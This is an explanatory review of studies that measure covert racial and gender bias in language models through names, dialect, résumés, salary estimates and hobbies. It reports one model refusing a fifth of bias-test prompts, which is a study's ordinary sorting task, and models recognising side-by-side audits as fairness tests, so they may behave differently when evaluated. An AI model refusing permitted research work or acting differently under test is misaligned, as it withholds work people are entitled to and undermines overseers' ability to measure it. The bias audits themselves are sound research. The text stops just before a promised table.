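Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the length of those steps can serve as a measure closer to reaction time. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that five such models produced before each answer.

Each prompt listed the names and categories and asked the model to sort one name according to a given rule. In half the prompts, the rule matched the stereotype, for example that men always go with career and women with family. In the other half, it went against the stereotype. The rule determines the correct answer in both cases, so the test measures only how much the model writes before answering. In the paper's illustration, a model used 64 tokens to put Steve under "career" and 192 to put him under "family".

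Four of the models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used more tokens in most of the ten tests when the rule went against the stereotype. For o3-mini, the average difference was 53 percent. Three of the tests paired typically white and typically Black names with "pleasant" and "unpleasant", and one of these used the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring experiment. o3-mini's effects on these three tests were medium-sized, with Cohen's *d* of 0.64 to 0.72. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b showed a reliable difference on only two of the three.

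Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse in the tests of race and gender, writing more when the rule followed the stereotype. It also refused 21 percent of all prompts, and 84 percent of those refusals came when the rule was stereotypical. The abbreviation "IAT" appeared in 16 percent of its reasoning texts, so on many trials the model had identified the task as a test of bias. By contrast, o3-mini refused 6 percent of prompts, and 85 percent of those refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype.

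Extra tokens indicate that a pairing is unusual, not necessarily that a model is prejudiced. All five models also wrote more when they had to sort flowers as "unpleasant" and insects as "pleasant". On race, the study shows that first names are enough to make a pairing unusual. This is better evidence of an association than the surname scores, but it comes from trials in which the models mostly sorted the names as the rule required.

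Reasoning before answering can also change a model's associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that enabling reasoning cut bias in association tests by up to 91 percent in some settings, though the effect varied with the model and the topic. Scores from models that answered immediately may therefore not accurately reflect bias in assistants that reason first.

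### Doubts about names as markers

Most studies of covert bias rely on names. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues argue in *ImplicitBBQ*, a 2026 benchmark, that studies shouldn't rely on names alone. (Wagh and Srivastava have a different benchmark with the same name.) No name reliably marks someone as poor. Names also suggest different things in different places. Jean is usually a woman's name in English and a man's name in French, and Sameer suggests a Hindu in some South Asian communities and a Muslim in others. One name can hint at gender, religion and region at once. Two lists of names for the same group can also lead to different conclusions about the same model.

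One example suggests that models may treat a well-known name much like an overt label. Llama 3.1 8B refused to tell a joke about Muslims and terrorism, and it refused again when the prompt said "Mohammed" instead. But it told a joke when the prompt described a person who prays five times a day.

The benchmark replaces names with traits and habits. The researchers drew 140 candidates from a database of common knowledge, asked 200 students which group each one suggested, and kept the 64 on which the students agreed well. Each question describes two people and asks something the text doesn't settle, so the right answer is "unknown". For example, a question might say that Person A has wrinkles and Person B has smooth skin, then ask which of them has trouble remembering a party.

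Eight open models gave that answer 88 percent of the time on average when the text named the groups, and 27 percent of the time when it gave traits instead. Their bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no lean towards the stereotype and 1 means a complete lean. With traits, the score was highest for caste (0.59), followed by social class (0.42) and age (0.34), and lowest for gender. The models were right at least 93 percent of the time when the traits were irrelevant, such as owning a blue pen, so the question format didn't cause the errors.

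Three commercial models did better. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.10 for traits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.03. GPT-5-mini named one of the two people more than half the time but showed no overall lean towards the stereotype. When the prompt included five worked examples and an instruction to be fair, the open models' average fell to 0.05, although the score for caste stayed at 0.19.

Some of these traits are hardly covert, such as "is homeless", a marker for poverty that comes close to stating it. The low scores for overt labels may also understate the models' bias, since BBQ has been public for years and developers may have trained on questions like it. Vedula and colleagues never scored names separately, so the claim that names understate bias rests on a single example, the joke about Mohammed. They had to drop race because the students didn't agree on any of the candidate markers for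 it. Despite their faults, names are one of the few practical ways to hint at race in a short text.

### Nineteen models rate 200 names

The largest study of names compares them with dialect in the same models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, between January and March 2026. Annotation means labelling texts, for example as angry or professional, and researchers and companies increasingly use models for it.

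For the experiment on names, Törnberg chose 40 first names for each of five groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and placed them in 211 short self-introductions. One gives a name and continues, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Each text appeared once with a minority name and once with a white name of the same gender. The models gave about four million yes-or-no answers to 39 questions, such as whether the person was more likely than not to be intelligent, lazy or hireable.

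The gap for each question is the share of yes answers for the minority name minus the share for the white name. A gap of +0.03 means three more yes answers per hundred for the minority name. The table shows some of the largest and most consistent gaps, averaged over the 19 models.

| Names | Higher than white names | Lower than white names | Hireable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | gossipy +0.019, sociable +0.017, nurturing +0.014, aggressive +0.012 | self-disciplined −0.060, warm −0.023, educated speaker −0.020, ambitious −0.019 | +0.031 |
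| Asian | intelligent +0.043, creative +0.026, analytical +0.018 | sociable −0.040, confident −0.036, leader −0.032, self-disciplined −0.031 | +0.030 |
| Arab | intelligent +0.038, ambitious +0.024, assertive +0.024, emotional +0.019 | compliant −0.030, self-disciplined −0.026, warm −0.024, angry −0.024 | +0.076 |
| Hispanic | intelligent +0.036, analytical +0.035, assertive +0.031, poor +0.022 | self-disciplined −0.028, good communicator −0.028, science or engineering background −0.027, leader −0.023 | −0.001 |

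Some of these associations match familiar stereotypes. The Asian profile, clever but not a leader, fits what career researchers call the bamboo ceiling, and parts of the Black and Hispanic profiles are also recognisable. Other associations don't match the stereotypes. Arab names made a person seem less angry, and Asian names made a person seem less self-disciplined, although Asian Americans are usually stereotyped as hard-working.

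The gaps are small, mostly two to four answers in a hundred, and few are reliable for any particular model. Törnberg ran 2,964 tests, one for each combination of model, question and minority group. After a correction that limits the share of false alarms, 116 were significant, or about 4 percent. Arab names significantly raised hireability in 12 models, and Black names significantly lowered self-discipline in 7. Black names also raised hireability, but not significantly in any single model.

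Törnberg therefore relies heavily on the models agreeing in direction. All 19 had a positive hireability gap for Black names, and 18 rated people with those names as more aggressive. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from 19 unrelated judges, because the models were trained on much the same web text and 8 of them come from OpenAI. They were also all given the same names in the same introductions, so any quirk in those materials would push every model the same way.

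The name lists have quirks that could affect the results. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest someone born a century ago, and the Arab men's names include Rajesh and Alain. The same 40 white names also served as the comparison for all four minority groups. All four groups show a penalty on self-discipline, which could arise if those white names happened to sound especially self-disciplined. The agreement between models shows that they respond alike to these names, but they might respond differently to another set.

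### The same models rate African American English

For the dialect experiment, Törnberg wrote 35 pairs of texts with the same content in standard English and AAE. Fifteen were self-introductions like those in the names experiment, and 20 were messages expressing frustration or confrontation. The AAE versions used nine documented features, including habitual "be" and the missing "is". The same 19 models answered 16 questions, 14 of them about the introductions and also part of the names experiment. For five of those, the effect of a Black name can be set beside the effect of dialect:

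| Question | Black name | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +0.031 | −0.305 |
| Professional tone | −0.009 | −0.774 |
| Educated speaker | −0.020 | −0.688 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.060 | −0.148 |
| Poor | +0.005 | +0.078 |

All 19 models judged writers less hireable when they used African American English (AAE), and the difference was significant in 14. AAE also made writers seem less intelligent (−0.179) and their messages seem angrier (+0.153) and more toxic (+0.091). Of the 304 dialect tests, 121 (40 percent) were significant. In the most extreme case, Llama 4 Maverick judged the writer likely to have been in prison 22 percent of the time when an introduction was in AAE, but never when the same content was in standard English.

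 For drug use, the shares were 0.4 percent with standard English and 27 percent with AAE.

The largest gaps are the weakest evidence of prejudice because they may reflect the informality of the text, and a self-introduction with "ain't" in it is informal by most people's standards. The models were much less inclined to draw conclusions about the writer's life. AAE lowered "educated speaker" by 0.688 but "attended university" by only 0.061, though the second gap may be small partly because few of the texts suggested a degree. Style is a poor explanation for Llama 4 Maverick's answers about prison and drugs.

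The format may also have widened the gaps. The models rated the texts in batches of ten that mixed the two varieties, and Kondapally and colleagues found that presenting both together often strengthens dialect bias. Törnberg also used rules to add the AAE features, which could give the texts more dialect features than ordinary writing has.

Even so, the difference in hireability results between names and dialect is hard to dismiss. A name is a weaker signal than a dialect, which could explain a smaller penalty but not an advantage. The cautious reading is that Black names brought no penalty on hireability in models that heavily penalised AAE. Törnberg suggests that training has overcorrected for names, the marker that auditors check most often. The result also fits the view that dialect is a special case.

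### From associations to treatment

Forced pairing tests matter mainly if they predict how a model treats people. To check whether they do, Bai and colleagues used a decision test in which the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns one to each of two options. For example, the model profiles Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then decides which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. Across the eight models, 65 percent of decisions went against the disadvantaged group, compared with the 50 percent expected without bias.

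They then had GPT-4 do the association test and make the decision in a single prompt, and analysed 617 responses. Each extra point on the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. In their fitted model, the chance of such a decision was about 61 percent when the score was 0 and 81 percent when it was 1. The score improved the prediction only modestly (a pseudo-R² of 0.097, where 0 means no improvement). A smaller run with Llama 3 8B gave a similar estimate.

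The study's design makes some link between associations and decisions likely. When GPT-4 chose a workshop leader, its own list pairing Julia with "wedding" was already in its context, and models tend to stay consistent with what they have written. The decision task also reused the words of the association test. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may make the test less realistic. They recommend using the association score as a first indicator of a problem, and note that psychologists still dispute how well the human IAT predicts behaviour.

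Across the racial categories, minority surnames had association scores near zero, yet in the hiring decisions the models gave the lower-status job to the minority candidate 72 to 78 percent of the time. The comparison is unfair, because the decision prompts in that round described people by accent, such as "a strong African accent", which is almost an overt label. But in the pilot, which used full names such as Lakisha Jones and Carrie Murphy, GPT-4 still gave the lower-status job to the Black candidate 74 percent of the time.

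In Törnberg's ratings, by contrast, models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, less ambitious and more aggressive, all of which should count against an applicant, but also as slightly more hireable. An unfavourable association therefore doesn't necessarily lead to an unfavourable judgement, even when both come from yes-or-no questions about the same text.

Most of GPT-4's bias disappeared when Bai and colleagues asked it about one person at a time instead of asking it to compare people. It approved of women studying science 91 percent of the time and of women studying humanities 100 percent of the time. In the paired version, it had usually assigned science to the man. A paired test is therefore more likely to predict how a model ranks two applicants than how it answers a question about one.

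## Hiring experiments that change the applicant's name

In Törnberg's ratings, a Black name made the writer of a short self-introduction seem slightly more hireable. A correspondence audit is closer to real screening because the model decides on applications for particular jobs. Many employers use screening software, and one supplier, Workday, faces a class action in California over alleged discrimination.

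Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level American jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Only their first and last names differed, and these came from the lists that two earlier teams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, and Kline and colleagues, had used on human employers. Gao and colleagues showed each model one applicant at a time and prompted it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

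GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models reliably did so. Nine of them favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and seven of those nine gaps remain significant after a correction for testing 14 models. These are six of the 14:

| Model | Applicants advanced | Gap (white minus Black), points | Pairs where only the white name advanced | Pairs where only the Black name advanced |
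|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (not significant) | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

The GPT-3.5-turbo gap is almost the same as the 2.1 percentage points that Kline and colleagues found among large employers, but those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91 percent. Its bias therefore shows mainly in its rejection rates, which were roughly 8 percent for applicants with white names and 10 percent for those with Black names.

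### Counting the pairs that disagree

A pair reveals the direction of a bias only if the model decides differently about its two applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo did so in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8 percent. The other pairs cancel out of the gap, which is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether a split like 953 to 443 could be chance. If the model had no preference for either kind of name, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and each side would get about 698. The test statistic measures how far the counts are from an even split:

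χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Here b and c are the two counts, and subtracting 1 corrects slightly for their being whole numbers. If there were no preference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in 5 percent of cases and 6.63 in 1 percent, so chance alone would almost never produce 186. The test assumes that pairs are independent, but four pairs share each advertisement. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole advertisements, and got a 95 percent interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

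McNemar's test checks only whether the differing answers favor one group, so it can miss another kind of unfairness, in which an applicant's name changes the answer but neither group loses out overall. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gave different answers for the two names in 2,803 pairs, or about 12 percent, twice the rate of GPT-3.5-turbo. Those differences split almost evenly between the groups, so the gap was close to zero. Some of them may have nothing to do with names. Gao and colleagues used the least random setting, which still doesn't guarantee the same answer twice, and they report no repeat runs with the same name.

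### One model for 2023

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal across generations of models and suggest that changes in post-training caused it. But one model can't show what models in general were like in 2023, and other experiments with GPT-3.5 gave different results.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. They changed the name, title and pronouns to make eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random, and removed details such as a mention of a husband. Eight models from 2023 and early 2024 summarised each candidate and then gave a hiring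 score from 1 to 5.

The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. GPT-3.5 was about average, so it favoured minority names in this experiment but white names in the other. The two experiments differ in the job, the amount of material, the answer format and possibly the version of the model, any of which could explain the conflicting results.

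*Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) describes a third experiment, in which five models wrote emails telling applicants the outcome of their applications. The prompt didn't specify the outcome. GPT-3.5 wrote an acceptance about 26 percent of the time for both Black and white names. In three of the five models, Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rate, but the largest difference between any two groups was under 4 percentage points in every model.

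The effect of a name also depended on the rest of the application. When the prompt called the applicant "somewhat qualified", Mistral 7B accepted 53 percent of white men and 43 percent of white women. When it called the applicant "highly qualified", both rates were 98 percent, and when it said "not qualified", both were below 1 percent. Names made a difference mainly in borderline cases, so an audit with few borderline applicants can miss a bias that another audit finds in the same model.

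The later half of the claimed reversal has better support, since none of the 13 newer models reliably favoured white names. Other experiments have found exceptions, including a 2025 one by Jiafu An and colleagues, cited in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave lower scores to Black men, but higher scores to women.

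Gao and colleagues found a similar change for gender. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by David Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions, and another in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

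Gao and colleagues also report that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, which would be consistent with both preferences having the same cause in training. But the pattern depends on including GPT-3.5-turbo. Across the 12 later models, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about −0.07, effectively zero. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest preference for women but no significant racial gap, and Llama 3.1 8B had the largest preference for Black names but only a small one for women.

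### Models that match résumés to jobs

The strongest recent evidence of bias against Black names comes from a different kind of model, the embedding model. It turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A search tool can then rank résumés by how closely they match a job description, without prompting a model to evaluate the applicants.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan tested three such models on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put different first names on each résumé, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. They selected the tenth of résumés that most closely matched each job description and checked whether each group was represented proportionally. White names did significantly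 better in 85.1 percent of the 27 tests. Men's names did better in 51.9 percent and women's in 11.1 percent. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), Wilson and Caliskan add that white men's names did better than Black men's in every test.

The 85.1 percent is a share of tests and doesn't measure how large the gaps were. It also depends on how common the names are. For the main results, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. They report that matching frequency differently can change which race's names are favored in most of the tests. An employer would receive names in roughly the 5.5-to-1 proportion, so the main result may predict what would happen in practice. But it doesn't distinguish a response to race from a preference for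 familiar names.

### Salary estimates and gendered wording

Keita and colleagues tested which salaries and jobs models recommend for an applicant and how they describe the person. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous public résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and white. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in name, honorific (Mr., Mrs. or Ms.), pronouns and a line about affiliations, which for some groups also mentioned a language. The men's versions also used words like "decisive", while the women's used words like "empathetic".

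Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) read every version in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the men's versions, by $756 to $2,715, or 0.98 to 2.82 percent of the women's average. The senior role didn't consistently narrow the gap.

Differences between racial groups were much less consistent. In the regular role, 19 of 30 comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. Each group had its own affiliation line, so even the significant differences may come from the activities mentioned in those lines. The white versions were also weak signals of race. When the researchers asked four models to identify the group, the models labelled white applicants as white only 8 percent of the time, and most of their other answers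 were that the group couldn't be determined.

The other two outputs showed smaller effects. The first job listed was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men than for women. Written recommendations used more adjectives describing warmth for women and more describing assertiveness for men, but much of this difference came from the models repeating words from the résumé.

To find out whether the pay gap came from the applicant's stated gender or from the gendered wording, Keita and colleagues swapped the two parts in 300 of the résumés. Some versions paired a man's name, honorific and pronouns with the women's wording, and others did the reverse. DeepSeek, as the regular recruiter, estimated pay 1.47 percent higher when the stated gender was male and 1.03 percent higher when the résumé used the men's wording. These two effects add up to the full gap of 2.50 percent, so stated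 gender accounts for 59 percent of it.

The name line also raised the regular recruiter's estimates in Llama and Mistral, but not in GPT-4o-mini. In the senior role, its effect was significant only in Llama. The men's wording raised the estimate by 1.03 to 2.85 percent in all eight combinations of four models and two roles. Removing names from résumés would therefore leave much of this gap in place.

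This is only partly evidence of covert bias. "Mr." and "he/him" are overt gender labels, and the researchers never varied the first name alone. The wording is a covert marker, but it may also carry relevant information, since "technical lead" implies a different kind of experience from "people manager."

### Women ahead in callbacks, men ahead in pay

The two audits seem to conflict, because most recent models favoured women for interviews while every model estimated higher pay for men. Setting their results side by side removes some of the conflict:

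| Model | Callback gap, men minus women (Gao and colleagues) | Pay gap, all cues (Keita and colleagues) | Pay gap from name, honorific and pronouns alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +1.92 points | +1.4% | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.85 points | +1.2% | −0.41% (not significant) |
| DeepSeek | −2.12 points | +2.3% | +1.47% |
| Llama (8B for callbacks) | −0.84 points | +2.2% | +1.33% |

The pay figures are for the regular recruiter. GPT-3.5 favoured men in both studies. GPT-4o-mini favoured women for interviews, and its pay gap in favour of men came from the wording, which Gao and colleagues didn't vary. Only the DeepSeek and Llama results still point in opposite directions when the wording is the same, and the versions of those models may differ between the studies.

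Those two results could still be consistent, because a callback decision is a judgement about whether someone deserves an interview, while a salary estimate is partly a prediction. Women do earn less than comparable men in the labour market that the training text describes. A model could therefore predict lower pay for a woman than for a man even when it rates her qualifications as equal or better. The prediction might be accurate, but an employer who used it to set an offer would reproduce the pay gap.

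A yes-or-no answer also changes only when an applicant is near the cutoff, while a salary estimate can change for everyone. A model that favors women in borderline cases and slightly lowers its salary estimate for all women would produce both results. Post-training may matter too, since rejecting a woman is more obvious discrimination than estimating her salary $1,000 lower. Neither study tested these explanations.

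There is some direct evidence that whether a model favors a group can depend on what it is asked to decide. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Huy Nghiem and colleagues in which some groups did better when models chose whom to hire but worse when the models set salaries.

### Summaries that change with the name

An employer may ask a model to summarize an applicant for a recruiter or another model, rather than to make a decision. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million such summaries. They used 1,073 synthetic résumés and real job postings, and gave each résumé eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Each summary had to report facts from the résumé in three sentences and explain in a fourth how well the applicant suited the job.

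The factual sentences changed little with the name, and the average tone hardly changed. The differences were in the fourth sentence, and mostly in a minority of cases. For one application to be a chief executive, Llama credited an applicant with an Asian woman's name with "the ability to direct staff". When the same résumé had a Black man's name, Llama wrote "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability". Only the second description reads as a record of work the applicant had done.

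To see whether this would affect hiring, the researchers had two models score applicants from 1 to 10 after reading the résumé, only the fourth sentence, or the whole summary. They then calculated a flip rate, the share of pairs of names for which one version passes a cut-off and the other fails. If six of the eight versions pass, for example, 6 × 2 = 12 of the 28 possible pairs disagree, and the flip rate is 43 percent. With summaries written by Gemma and a cut-off of 6, the average flip rates were:

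| What the scoring model read | GPT-4o-mini scoring | Gemma scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Reading only the fourth sentence made decisions less stable, but it didn't consistently help or hurt any group. McNemar's test misses this kind of instability, and so would an employer who compared only group averages. Decisions were much more stable with the whole summary, because the facts in it limited the effect of the evaluation. The scores from full résumés, by contrast, did differ by group.

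Much of the instability occurs even when the name stays the same. When changing the name caused an unusually large shift in the fourth sentence, rerunning the model with the same name also caused a large shift in 72 to 88 percent of cases. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be about 20 percent. Changing the name mostly affects applications for which the model's output already varies between runs. This suggests a simple check, which is to run the same application twice and send it to a person if the two summaries differ a lot.

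### What else a name signals

A name can suggest race, gender, class, age or nationality, and in India it can also suggest caste. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often. It also describes an experiment with interview transcripts in which changing names associated with caste, region or gender had no significant effect.

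Researchers can control some of these signals more easily than others. Gao and colleagues gave both applicants in a pair the same age, so an old-fashioned name was less likely to make one seem older. Class is harder, because an identical degree doesn't stop a name from suggesting a poorer family. The main studies handled the problem in different ways:

| Study | Names | Checks on the names | Main gap |
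|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | First and last names from two human audits | Same age and education within each pair | Class and how common the names are |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 20 full names per group, from voter records | Asked the models to guess race and gender | Class and how common the names are |
| Wilson and Caliskan | 20 first names per group, one surname | Compared ways of matching frequency | Class |
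| Keita and colleagues | 670 to 1,452 full names per group | Same age band; asked models to guess the group | Names never varied alone |
| Nghiem and colleagues | 40 first names per group | Compared name changes with reruns; checked name length | Class |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five full names per group | Left out each name in turn | Class |

Asking models to guess the applicant's group from the name is a useful check, because a null result means little if the model did not associate the name with a group. In most cases, the models that Gaebler and colleagues tested guessed the intended group more than 90 percent of the time. But a name that suggests race may also suggest other things, which this check does not detect.

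Another problem, specific to language models, is that a common name is often one token, while a rarer one takes several. Some models read Emily as a single token but split Emilee into "Emi" and "lee". In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined how 12 tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, handle nearly half a million first names from Florida voter records. Among the more common names, 47.2 percent of those associated with white people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6 percent of those associated with Black people. A difference remained after adjustment for the names' frequency and length.

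They then compared single-token names with split names from the same racial and gender group, matched for frequency and length. Partway through processing, three models on average gave words for competence a slightly higher probability after the single-token names. An audit could therefore mistake an effect of spelling for an effect of race. It is unclear how much this matters for decisions, since the effect was weak in one model and, for competence, reversed in the models' final output. Nghiem and colleagues also found that a difference in length between two names didn't make a large change in the summary more likely, whereas a difference in race usually did.

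Even with a well-matched pair, researchers can't tell whether one name lowered the score or the other raised it unless they also test the résumé without a name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) includes this test, and some models scored named résumés lower than the nameless version while others scored them higher. One Gemini model marked down Black, Hispanic and white applicants alike on a résumé that was too weak for the job. If only the named versions had been compared, names would have seemed to have no effect.

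### Prompts, list order and recognisable tests

Prompt wording can also change the results, but its effects differ between experiments. An and colleagues used 820 combinations of wording, job and qualifications, and the ranking of the groups varied among them. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt four ways, left out the interviews, added an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, and moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 still favoured women and minorities each time. Gao and colleagues used a single prompt, which gave the employer, job title, place and date but no description of the work. The omission matters because Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that realistic details in a hiring prompt can bring out a bias.

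Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to measure how the test itself affects the results. They gave five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, identical applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care under 40 names. The models rated the applications, made yes-or-no decisions on them and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the gap between Black and white applicants in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

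This is good evidence against a large racial gap in these models, at least with these applications. But there were only 12 base profiles for each kind of decision, so few applicants may have been borderline enough for a name to matter. Gao and colleagues also audited one of the models, Qwen3.5-397B, and found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran found that its ratings slightly favoured Black names too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

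Applicants listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average. In standardised terms, this was about twice the largest effect of race or gender, although the data can't establish that the two effects differ in size.

The researchers also caught an error in one of their own analyses, where two reworded prompts seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 for Black applicants. The schedule had assigned weaker applications to the Black names, and the penalty disappeared when the researchers compared names on the same applications. An audit can make this error whenever it doesn't give every name to every application.

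Models might also behave well because they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names associated with different races, the models always rated them equally, and in 89 percent of cases described the request as a test of fairness or bias. They did exactly the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the otherwise identical text may have been enough to reveal the test. When they read a single application, they never called the request a test without being asked. Recognition is therefore a bigger problem for side-by-side tests than for audits like the one by Gao and colleagues, which showed one applicant at a time.

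Finally, a model can show no bias in every name experiment and still respond to group membership. Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real teaching applications, and the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed. Those differences could reflect real differences in qualifications. But the models could still accurately infer applicants' race and gender from what was left, and an experiment that changes only the name can't detect bias based on those inferences.

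## Experiments with hobbies, activities and memberships

A résumé without a name still contains many covert markers, such as languages, sports, clubs and volunteer work, from which a reader can often guess the applicant's background. These markers are harder to test than names because an employer can also learn something useful about the applicant from a club or hobby. A model that prefers one applicant's hobbies may be responding to the group they suggest, to a skill or to social class.

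### Nameless résumés in Singapore

In 2026, researchers in Singapore ran a large test of such markers. They took 100 job descriptions in 20 occupations, including nurse, waiter and fund manager, and had a language model write a résumé for each, with a placeholder for the name. They gave each applicant weaknesses, such as too little experience, so that the models wouldn't give everyone top marks.

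The researchers then added a section of additional information, with a line each for languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote five versions of this section for men and five for women from each of four groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and white. That makes 40 versions for each job and 4,000 in total. Nothing else on the résumé changed, so the same nurse could appear with any of these:

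| Version | Languages | Activities | Volunteering | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese man | English, Mandarin | Basketball team (captain) | Refereeing youth basketball | Basketball, English football, fantasy football |
| Malay woman | English, Malay | Malay dance | Teaching traditional dance to children | Performing at weddings, watching cultural performances |
| Indian man | English, Tamil | Cricket team | Coaching underprivileged young people | Competitive cricket, console gaming, gym training |
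| White woman | English, Dutch, French | Equestrian club (dressage) | Helping at riding sessions for disabled people | Horse riding, animal care, Pilates |

Some of the activities, such as the Malay Cultural Society and the Chinese Chess Club, are close to overt labels. Others would mean little outside Singapore. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, and they warn that the results measure how models react to strong hints, not how much discrimination real applicants face.

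Eighteen models judged the résumés, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Which markers reveal gender and ethnicity

The researchers also asked models to guess each applicant's gender and ethnicity. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model misses members of a group and when it wrongly puts other people in that group. To find out which lines mattered, they compared résumés with different numbers of markers:

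| Markers on the résumé | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 |
| All four, including hobbies | 0.980 |

Languages did not indicate gender, as one would expect when men and women in the same group speak mostly the same ones. Activities raised the score the most, but they also had the most room to raise it because they came before volunteering and hobbies. Hobbies might have raised it just as much if they had come first.

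With only the language line, the score for ethnicity was already about 0.97 to 0.99, and it stayed there as the researchers put activities and volunteering back. The experiment didn't test whether hobbies or activities could reveal ethnicity without languages, because languages were always the last marker left. Adding other hints could hardly raise a score that already stood at 0.97. But a line about crowd control at the procession for Thaipusam, a Hindu festival, would surely suggest an Indian applicant even if the résumé listed no languages.

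A check with human readers used the opposite order. Thirty-two working professionals in Singapore, 29 of them Chinese, each judged five résumés. The researchers revealed the activities, volunteering and hobbies one at a time in random order, then the languages. The readers answered "cannot determine" for ethnicity 87.5 percent of the time before any of these appeared and 3.8 percent of the time at the end, when nobody mistook one ethnic group for another in 160 judgements. Their guesses improved as the lines appeared, which suggests that markers other than languages also reveal ethnicity, at least to people who live in Singapore.

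### Two hiring tasks

In one task, the model compared a résumé containing the additional section to a neutral résumé, the same document without that section, and either picked the stronger applicant or declared a tie. A group's win rate is the share of these comparisons that its résumés win, and it should be 0.5 if the added lines make no difference.

In the other task, the model read one résumé at a time and scored it from 1 to 100 for the job. The 40 versions and the neutral résumé have the same work history and education, so all 41 should tie for the highest score. The top-score rate is how often a group gets the highest score given for a job, and it should ideally be 100 percent for every group. The rate is very sensitive to small differences, because if 40 résumés score 72 and one scores 73, only that one gets the top score.

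These are the win rates, averaged over the 18 models and both genders. The last row is the average of the other three, weighted by the number of jobs.

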